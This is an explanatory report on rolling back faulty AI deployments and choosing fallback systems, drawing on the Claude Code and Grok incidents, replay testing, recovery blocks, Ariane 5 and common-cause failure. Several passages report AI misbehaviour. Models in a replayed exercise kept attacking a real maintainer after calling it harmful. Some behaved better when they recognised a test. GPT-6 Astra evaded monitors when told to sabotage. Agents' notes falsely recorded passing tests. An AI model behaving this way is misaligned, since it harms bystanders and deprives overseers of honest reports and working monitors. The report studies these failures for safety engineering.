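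For a deployed system, rolling back works best when the operator knows exactly what they changed. This was true for two of the three faults behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026. Anthropic restored the old reasoning setting on 7 April and removed the length limits from the system prompt on 20 April. It repaired the third fault, the bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning, on 10 April. Restoring the program from before 26 March should have stopped that bug too, but the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

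Reverting to an older model would not have been a safe fix for an earlier problem at the same company. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident record, describes a bug that affected Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company later found that it had also affected Opus 3, another older model. The fault was therefore probably in something the three models shared, and a customer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 3 could have run into it again.

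Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a harder case because explanations of their cause differ. On 8 July the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes Grok's account, which blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and called this "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added outdated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. After 16 hours, xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X. It later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

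If that account is complete, restoring an earlier model would not have fixed the fault, because that model would have received the same outdated instructions. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Undoing only the 7 July update would have left that instruction in place. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably contributed, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that the bot had been too compliant with users' prompts. Removing bad instructions can stop such posts but leave a model that will write them again if it is prompted for them.

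How long each fault lasted depended mostly on how quickly someone noticed it and found the cause.

| Fault | What ended it | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower reasoning setting | Return to the old setting | 34 days |
| Claude Code: repeated deletion of reasoning | Repair | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limits in the prompt | Return to the old prompt | 4 days |
| Claude, 2025: first bug | Fix | 30 days |
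| Claude, 2025: second bug | Fix | 10 days |
| Grok: outdated instructions | Disabling the bot, then removing the code | 16 hours |

Even a one-hour rollback comes late if the faulty version has been in service for 34 days. In the example of the million conversations, the new version would have failed 680,000 times by then.

### What a rollback costs

Rolling back gives up whatever the new version improved. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting to shorten waits. In its tests, the lower setting was much faster and only slightly worse for most tasks. Restoring the old default brought back the risk of long waits, though most users had reason to prefer better answers.

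An older model may also be worse at finding the fault. After tracing the session bug, Anthropic asked two models to review the code change that had caused it and gave them the other code they needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A company that had blamed Opus 4.7 for the bad results and rolled back to Opus 4.6 would have switched to the model that missed the bug.

Losing a security fix is more serious. Suppose that in the earlier example the new version also fixed a flaw that made the old one disclose private data in 0.1% of the million conversations. Rolling back would prevent 12,000 bad answers a day but cause 1,000 disclosures, so it would be worthwhile only if a disclosure did less than 12 times as much harm as a bad answer. The 0.1% could also rise quickly, because attackers who learn that the flaw is back can exploit it. An operator may be able to avoid this choice by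 restoring the old model and keeping the new filters, but it would need to test that combination.

The rollback itself can also fail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to the software of a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. After each new version took over, they introduced disturbances such as sensor noise or delayed movements. Rolling back restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of 240 attempts.

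One safeguard was to check before each upgrade that the robot could still recover afterwards. When Qin and colleagues recalculated the results without this safeguard, the rollback success rate fell to 58.3%. In their example, a new grasping program succeeds more often but skips a check of the arm's alignment. Each grasp stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so rolling back the upgrade becomes less reliable. The exact rates apply only to this simulation, but the mistake resembles the one in Hilton's database example.

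### Replaying the failure on older versions

An operator can find out whether an older version is better by giving it the inputs on which the current one failed. The check has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on the current version.
2. Replay it on each version that the operator could restore.
3. Find the earliest version that shows it.
4. Vary the wording and the circumstances.
5. Compare the failure rates and the costs, then decide.

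The first step is easy to skip when users are angry, but the later results mean little without it. If the current version behaves well in the replay, the replay lacks something that caused the failure, and an older version will probably behave well too. With Claude Code's session bug, for example, a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. To reproduce a failure, operators need a record of the prompt, settings, memory and tool results as well as the user's words.

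Replaying recorded failures on the current version also gives the operator a baseline failure rate. This is needed because a version that failed once on a request may handle it properly the next time. If the current version fails on 50% of the replays and an older version does too, the older version is no improvement. An operator who had replayed the failures only on the older version might think it had prevented half of them.

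Good behaviour can be just as much a matter of chance. In one of the 2026 security-test incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic reran the model many times from that point in the transcript, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, and most other Claude models never did. An operator who saw only the original run would have thought the research model much more cautious than it was.

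The second step could use deployment simulation, a method OpenAI developed for testing new models. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, deletes the last answer in each, and has a candidate model write a new one. Staff then look for new kinds of failure and estimate how often each will occur. An operator could use an older version as the candidate.

Unlike a collection of difficult test questions, such conversations are typical of what users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the main remaining problems are collecting enough conversations and detecting the bad answers among them. OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.4. Among the kinds of failure whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from challenging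 prompts.

Operators without many conversations of their own may be able to test with public ones. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection on five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It graded the answers for 19 kinds of failure and compared the results with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones.

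An operator needs to test the old version on both a random sample of conversations and the ones that went wrong. The random sample gives an estimate of the old version's average failure rate. The recorded failures give an estimate of how often it fails where the current version did, and therefore how much of the present trouble a rollback will stop. Neither test fully covers long conversations, because the earlier answers in the replay come from the version that failed. For example, a flattering chatbot may already have encouraged a user's delusion for an hour before the older version takes over.

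Finding the earliest version that shows the failure helps date the fault and so find its cause. If every version since the fault appeared has it, the operator can repeatedly test the middle version and discard half the list, so 16 versions take about four rounds. AI models don't always meet that condition. Attempts to leave the sandbox rose and fell from one Claude model to the next, so a good result for a middle version would not have shown that all the earlier ones were good. Testing every version is safer when there are only a few.

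If even the oldest version fails, every version may be receiving the same faulty prompt or data in the replay. The operator can check whether the model or the prompt is at fault by testing the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. Anthropic ran a similar comparison when it tested the length limits on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Qin and colleagues' experiments support one further test before the switch, called shadow running, in which the candidate version receives live inputs alongside the active one but its outputs have no effect. Of the problems they detected, 40% were found through shadow running. Tests in an isolated environment had missed every case in which a program kept retrying under real timing conditions. Operators could regularly run an older version this way, so that they already know how it handles current requests when an incident begins.

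### Why the wording has to vary

A version that passes one replay may fail when the same situation is described in slightly different words. When Järviniemi and colleagues resumed AISI's July incident, they systematically varied the situation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the software maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. After the researchers added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

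An operator who had tested the model by asking it questions would have concluded that a little more information solved the problem. The result also depended on which question was asked. Six of the seven models gave answers about harm that conflicted with their actions, but when asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed clear evidence of a conflict. The operator should therefore have each version carry out the task in a replay and judge it by its actions.

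### How many replays are enough

Suppose an older version completes 300 replays without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* independent replays with no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

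| Replays with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

The old version in the earlier example fails in 0.8% of conversations and would cause 8,000 failures a day in service. Even so, it has a 45% chance of getting through 100 replays without a failure and a 9% chance of getting through 300. Telling the two versions apart also takes more than a few hundred replays. With 300 replays of each version, the operator should expect about six failures from the new one and two or three from the old, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 3,000 replays of each, it should expect about 60 and 24, which is much harder to explain by chance.

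The rule assumes that the replays are independent samples of the conversations the operator cares about. Replaying a single conversation 3,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that conversation but is little evidence about any other. Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3% suggests that AISI ran each model at least a few hundred times, but on only 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, but even if it had 300 independent runs, its attack rate could still be up to 1%. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so the uncertainty about new scenarios is larger.

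### When a model recognises the test

More replays do not help if a version behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 10% of real tasks. The newer one recognises 80% of the replays as tests and behaves well in all of those, so its measured rate is 2%. The older one recognises none, so its measured rate is 10%. The operator would conclude that rolling back makes misbehaviour five times as common, although the rate in real tasks would stay at 10%.

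After reading transcripts by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues think that recognising the test may partly explain Opus 5.5's better conduct in the replayed incident. How often a model recognises a test is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned the possibility in its reasoning, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but searching only the written reasoning could still miss many cases of recognition.

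A model can also behave worse because it recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra treated its surroundings as simulated so often that AISI left it out of the replayed incident. With such a model, an operator may be unable to tell from a replay whether rolling back would help.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that could help a model recognize a test, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for using them. Replay is harder for agents. An operator can't let an old version send real emails or payments during a test, so someone has to simulate the tools, and the model may notice. Shadow running offers partial protection because the old version receives current, real inputs, but it can't show what would have happened after that version's first action.

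### What regulators require

Laws that require providers to withdraw a faulty AI system offer little guidance on choosing its replacement. Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

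The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to act if they judge a model's systemic risks unacceptable, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. They also agree to reassess the risks before going ahead. In the United States, Manage 2.4 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary risk framework recommends that organisations have working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

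None of the three explicitly requires evidence that the replacement lacks the fault. Article 20 comes closest, because it requires a corrected system to comply with the Act. A provider that restored an earlier version with the same defect would still be in breach.

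## Fallback systems and what triggers them

An operator that withdraws a model has to replace it or stop offering the service. An earlier version is often the quickest replacement because the operator already has it, but it tends to have the most in common with the withdrawn model.

| Fallback | What it shares with the main system | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Usually the base model, much of the training data, the tools and the stored data | Recent improvements, perhaps security fixes |
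| Smaller model from the same company | Often the training data and methods, sometimes the larger model's own answers | Ability on difficult tasks |
| Another company's model | Much of the same public text, and any prompt or documents the operator passes on | Behaviour the operator has already tested |
| Simple rule-based system | The input data and the operator's understanding of the task | Help with anything the rules don't cover |
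| A person | The record of the case so far | Speed, low cost and round-the-clock service |
| Switching off | Nothing | The whole service |

A fallback model from another company has a different origin, but leading models from different companies still give many of the same wrong answers. A person who takes over from an agent can also be misled, because they may believe the agent's notes when those notes wrongly record that its tests passed.

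Switching a system off is the safest choice when stopping is safe, as it usually is for a nuclear reactor. Bishop describes a design often used in shutdown systems, in which two separately written programs run side by side and the system shuts down if they disagree. He calculates that if each program has a 75% chance of being free of faults, the pair has a 94% chance of being safe, compared with 84% for a majority vote among three. The drawback is needless shutdowns, because one faulty program is enough to cause a disagreement. A company can usually switch off a chatbot safely, as xAI did with Grok, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them split between two places.

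### Recovery blocks

Most fallbacks need some test to decide when they take over. In 1975 Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, published a standard way of combining the two, called the recovery block. Unlike voting, it runs one version at a time. *Backward error recovery* gives the procedure:

1. The program runs the main routine, saving the old value of any shared variable that the routine changes.
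2. It applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program keeps it and moves on.
3. If the result fails, or the main routine crashes, the program restores the saved values.
4. It runs an alternate routine from that restored state and applies the test again.
5. It continues until a result passes or no alternates remain, in which case it reports an error.

Restoring the values prevents the alternate from starting with data that the main routine has damaged. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, points out that restoration becomes complicated if the failed routine has already affected equipment under its control. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent has already sent a payment.

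The alternate can help only when the acceptance test detects a fault. Suppose a routine has to sort the list 3, 1, 2, and the test checks that the result is in ascending order and has the same total as the original. A faulty routine that returns 2, 2, 2 passes both checks, so the program never runs the alternate, even if the alternate would have sorted the list correctly.

A programmer could improve that test by checking that every original number is still there. Avižienis notes that an acceptance test has to be specific to each service, while voting can use one general method of comparison. Acceptance tests are much harder to write for a chatbot because people ask it for thousands of different things. AI companies therefore often use another AI model as the test.

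*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, says recovery blocks assume that the acceptance test recognises errors and that the alternates are independent of one another and of the test. Melliar-Smith's main concern was that this independence might not exist. If the same misunderstanding underlies both the program and the test, the test will accept the wrong result.

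Tests based on a specification are poor at finding mistakes in it. In an experiment that Bishop reviews, developers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program from one specification, and 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, the developers had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of those 12.

Melliar-Smith also saw recovery blocks as a way to keep improving flight-control software without making it less reliable. Engineers would begin with a fairly simple program and an acceptance test, and validate both at great expense. They could then run a more ambitious program first, with the validated one as its alternate. The older program is a good fallback here because engineers have checked it more strictly than its successor, an advantage that few AI checkpoints have.

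### When the test misses the failure

Premise 4 requires the operator to notice the failure in time, and a recovery block relies on an acceptance test for this. Suppose the main system fails on 100 requests, the test catches 70% of these failures, and the backup fails on 40% of the requests it receives. The test misses 30 failures, which reach users. The backup receives the other 70 requests and gets 28 of them wrong. Users therefore still experience failures on 58 of the 100 requests.

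In general, if the test catches a share *d* of failures and the backup's conditional failure rate on those is *c*, the share that remains is

(1 − *d*) + *d* × *c*.

| Share of failures the test catches | Backup fails on 10% | Backup fails on 40% | Backup fails on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% remain | 70% remain | 90% remain |
| 70% | 37% remain | 58% remain | 86% remain |
| 90% | 19% remain | 46% remain | 82% remain |
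| 99% | 11% remain | 41% remain | 80% remain |

Even a perfect backup would leave 30 of the 100 failures uncorrected if the test catches 70% of them. A full recovery block does a little better than the table shows because it also tests the backup's answers. If it catches 70% of the backup's 28 wrong answers, about 20 of the 28 affected users get an error message and 8 get a wrong answer.

Real monitors have similar catch rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for dangerous cybersecurity requests. A fast classifier, set to catch at least 90% of content about cybersecurity, passes what it finds to a slower model that judges how dangerous it is. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic, since the set included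 some examples that an earlier version had missed. Expert testers who tried to get past the monitor found 132 cases it should have blocked.

OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged in the difficult set were dangerous. If a monitor like this triggers a fallback, false alarms will send requests the main system handled correctly to a fallback system that may handle them incorrectly.

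Suppose a chatbot fails in 20,000 of a million conversations, and the test again catches 70% of the failures, but only a quarter of the conversations it flags are real failures. It then flags 56,000 conversations, including 42,000 false alarms. After the fallback handles the flagged conversations, 11,600 of the original failures remain, and if it fails on 5% of the false alarms, it adds 2,100 new ones. The total is 13,700 failures, a reduction of about 32% instead of the 42% in the simpler example. If people handled the flagged conversations instead, at five minutes each, the company would need nearly 600 of them working eight-hour shifts to cover a million conversations a day.

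A test can also become less effective when the main model changes. In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work outside the company for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

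Those results come from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would explain this, but so would a monitor that missed more misbehaviour. An operator that keeps its old monitor for a new model therefore needs to test the monitor again.

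### Ariane 5

Detecting a failure doesn't help if the backup has already failed in the same way. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the failure of the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. The backup unit was running alongside the active one and had the same hardware and software.

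1. Both units were running a routine that aligned their instruments before lift-off. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from the earlier Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds than Ariane 4 early in its flight. About 37 seconds in, a number related to this speed became too large for the 16-bit format into which the routine was converting it, which holds values up to 32,767.
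3. The conversion error made the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason one data cycle later, and each cycle lasted 72 milliseconds.
4. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped. It read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
5. The rocket veered off course, began to break apart and destroyed itself.

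The active unit did report its failure. The problem was the backup, which ran the same program on almost the same measurements and so was virtually certain to fail from the same fault. The Ariane programme had designed its error handling for random hardware faults, such as a broken chip, but in this case the error handling switched off two units whose hardware still worked.

Switching off the units also did damage, because a unit that has shut down cannot work out the rocket's orientation again in flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, says that no sensor should stop sending best-effort data.

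The programme had presumably kept the alignment routine because its software worked well on Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They believed the other three could not grow too large. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. An older AI model's good record has the same weakness if it dates from when users asked for different things or the model had fewer tools.

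### A simple system behind a complex one

Lui Sha, whose 2001 article questioned the value of voting, described a design called Simplex in which the backup is much simpler than the main system. A complex controller operates the machine while it stays within a range of conditions from which a simple, verified controller can keep it safe. The simple controller takes over before the machine leaves that range.

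Suppose a complex program drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the simple controller should take over when the obstacle is 25 metres away, plus a safety margin. This trigger depends only on the speed and the distance, whereas an acceptance test is difficult to write because it has to check whether the complex program's decisions are good.

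An older version can serve as the fallback if the new one stays within conditions the old one can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a simpler backup based on those of the older 747.

An AI task suits this design if someone can state the essential safety requirement briefly, a program can check when the system is close to breaking it, and a simple action will then keep things safe. The online shop with faulty refunds could meet these conditions. An ordinary program could pay small refunds by fixed rules and hold the rest for staff. Customers would wait longer, but the shop would not have to rely on any model's judgement.

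Similar controls can limit what an agent does. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers of agents that can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against what the user has authorised. It also advises them to deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and block actions when the review system is unavailable. These controls can prevent harm but leave the task unfinished.

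Flattery is much harder to handle this way because nobody has a short rule for when encouragement becomes harmful. A company could replace some answers to a user in crisis with a fixed message and a helpline number. But it would still need a test to recognise the crisis, and that test can miss cases.

### Where AI companies send flagged requests

By 2026, AI companies were using older models as fallbacks for individual requests, mainly to prevent misuse. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable, a line of Anthropic's most capable models, along with any files and search results the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar checks for two Opus models.

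| Model in use | Subject of the flagged request | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Biology and chemistry, or building advanced language models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology, or building advanced language models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
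| Any of these | Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | None |

Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, and the conversation stays on the fallback model unless the user changes back. Changing back may trigger the same check again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Customers who use Anthropic's programming interface get no automatic switch unless they set one up.

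Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose Opus 5 as the fallback because it is less capable in biology and so would be less useful to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would affect many harmless ones. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Most of the earlier fallbacks were therefore probably false alarms by the company's own standards.

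A less capable model is a sensible fallback against misuse even if it shares most of the main model's faults. Lower capability gives less assurance against misbehaviour by the model itself. For example, cybersecurity requests flagged on Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, which tried to leave its sandbox more than twice as often as Opus 5 in Anthropic's test.

OpenAI sent some high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to less capable models. With GPT-5.6, some requests wait for an additional safety check, and OpenAI may give the user the choice of retrying on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. API customers may instead receive an error or temporarily lose access, which amounts to switching the model off for them.

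### Sending individual requests back to the old version

A company could also use the new version for most requests and the old one only for those it would handle better. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested this idea in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for questions that an old version answered correctly and its successor got wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

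Their counts can also be used to calculate how often an older version fails on the questions its successor gets wrong, a figure missing from the leaderboard studies. The table gives these rates for GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Update | Old version's average failure rate | Old version's failure rate where the new one failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 9% | 62% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 18% | 63% |
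| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 21% | 59% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 58% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 solved 91% of all the problems but only 38% of those that Qwen3 got wrong. The mistakes were mathematical and the models were small, so these rates may not apply to misbehaviour by large models.

To use an old version selectively, an operator needs to predict which requests to send back without knowing the right answers. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. They then sent the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk to the old version. For three updates that they highlighted, signals comparing the two versions gave these results, with the numbers of answers calculated from their published rates:

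| Update and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 12 | 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, short programs | 8 | 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming problems | 5 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma update showed a clear net gain, which came from three of 164 problems. In the other two updates, the old version lost at least as many right answers as it gained.

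The trigger has to find requests that the new version gets wrong and the old one gets right. Low confidence suggests that the new version may be wrong, but it is little indication of whether the old one is right. Sheng and Lu measured how often the new model's confidence was lower on a question where the update had caused an error than on one where it had not. On a set of exam questions, it was lower 82% to 85% of the time when they included only questions the old model had answered correctly. Across all the questions, which is closer to an operator's situation, the figure was 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

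Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after they had the results, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance. Using the new model's confidence as the signal would have caught 40% of the errors the Qwen update introduced, more than the signal in the table did, but none of the 17 errors the Gemma update introduced.

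## What failure independence would require

In Sheng and Lu's tests, old versions failed on 59% to 83% of the school mathematics problems that their successors got wrong. An operator who wants a backup that fails on different requests may look for one that its supplier calls independent. But people use that word for three different claims:

- Different origin: different people made the two systems, or made them from different materials.
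- Different failures observed: testers ran both systems on the same inputs, and the systems mostly failed on different ones.
- Independence demonstrated: testers ran enough inputs to show that a failure of the main system hardly changes the backup's chance of failing.

Knight and Leveson had the third claim in mind when they told critics of their radar experiment that independence is "a statistical property and must be tested statistically".

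A short test can't show whether a main system and its backup fail independently. Suppose each fails on 10 of 1,000 test requests, and never on the same one. Even if the backup had a 25% chance of failing on each request that the main system fails on, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no overlap in ten failures.

Testers can never show that two systems fail exactly independently, only that any dependence is below some limit. Suppose the main system and its backup each fail on 1% of requests. To be 95% confident that they fail together at most twice as often as independent systems would, testers need about 600 failures of the main system, with the backup failing on only six of those requests. Collecting 600 failures takes about 60,000 tests. If each system failed on only 0.1% of requests, the same assurance would take about six million tests, because coincident failures would be a hundred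 times rarer.

### What two AI systems can share

| What the systems share | What separating it would take | Common cause this would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of good behaviour | Two groups that each write their own rules for the task | An omission or ambiguity that misleads both developers |
| Pretraining data | Two collections of text with little overlap | A misconception or planted document in both collections |
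| Base weights | A second pretraining run from different starting weights | A bad tendency or backdoor already in the weights |
| Example data | Different writers, and no answers from the other system | The same gap or bad habit in the examples |
| Rewards and graders | Different human raters, and grading models built on different bases | A scoring error that encourages the same behaviour in both |
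| Evaluations | Separately written tests and separate testers | A fault that one set of tests misses in both |
| Prompts and tools | Separate instructions, documents and logins | A wrong refund limit or an outdated policy |
| Hardware and staff | Different data centres, serving software and engineers | An outage, a serving bug or one engineer's mistake |

Specifications are especially hard to make independent. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a simple reactor protection program, with experienced programmers and good quality control. Every fault found when the finished programs ran side by side came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults were in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently, but two were shared by two versions. Developers could write separate specifications,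 but Bishop warns that these may not be equivalent. If one company tells its model to give drug doses and another tells its model to refuse, the models will disagree even when both work as intended.

Giving the two systems separate base weights is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model. It would stop a backdoor from passing through the weights and make subliminal learning between the systems less likely. But if both models were pretrained on the same text, they could still learn the same misconception from it.

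Separating examples and graders takes less work, but developers can easily mix them again by accident. A team that builds a backup from scratch but uses the main model to grade the backup's answers passes on some of the main model's blind spots.

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a guide Preckshot wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994, ranks the ways of separating people. Using a different company has the most effect, followed by a different management team in the same company, then different engineers, and finally different testers or installers. Management ranks above engineering because managers control the resources and the working culture. In the GPT-4o case, a second team of engineers might not have helped much if the same managers had chosen the version that users liked best.

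### Why a second supplier may not be enough

A model bought from another company is built by different staff, usually with different base weights and reward signals, but developers all take much of their pretraining text from the public web. A popular misconception, or a few hundred documents planted by an attacker, could therefore affect several companies' models. Companies also compete on the same public benchmarks. A weakness that those benchmarks don't measure doesn't lower any company's ranking, so it can survive in all of their models.

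Some suppliers also train their models on one another's outputs. In distillation, developers train a model on answers collected from a stronger one. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale by sending millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said that one of the companies, Moonshot AI, used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3.

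If that is right, an operator who backs up Fable 5 with Kimi-K3 has models from different companies in different countries, but one is partly derived from the other. The agencies were concerned with lost capabilities and don't report whether any faults were passed on too.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 among the sources. But R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so the original R1 can't have been trained on its output.

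A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents gives separate evidence that the practice is widespread (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

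At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

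That argument about capability matters less to an operator choosing a backup, because a small set of examples can pass on a fault even if it adds little to a model's general ability. The Chinese reply doesn't help the case for independence either, because if distillation is standard, many suppliers' models may be related. Customers also can't count on being told about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones, so a supplier that has broken those terms has a reason not to disclose it.

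One of the agencies' recommendations could create a new common cause of failure. The agencies advise US companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If several developers trained on the same altered answers, their models could learn the same errors.

### The beta factor

Engineers in other industries use the term common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a nuclear-industry definition that requires the components to be in a failed state at the same time or within a short interval. For an AI fallback, the input matters more than the timing, because an unrepaired shared fault can make the backup fail on a similar request weeks after the switch.

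Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, commonly express the effect of shared causes as a single number, the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the fraction of component failures that result in a common-cause failure. The calculation treats all other failures as independent.

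Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job. Each fails with probability 0.001 when needed, and beta is 10%.

1. A shared cause makes both channels fail with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
2. Each channel fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so both do so with probability 0.0009² = 0.00000081.
3. The total is about 0.000101, or 101 failures in a million uses.

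Assuming independence would give 0.001² = 0.000001, about a hundred times too low. A third channel would hardly help, because in the simple version of the model a shared cause disables every channel.

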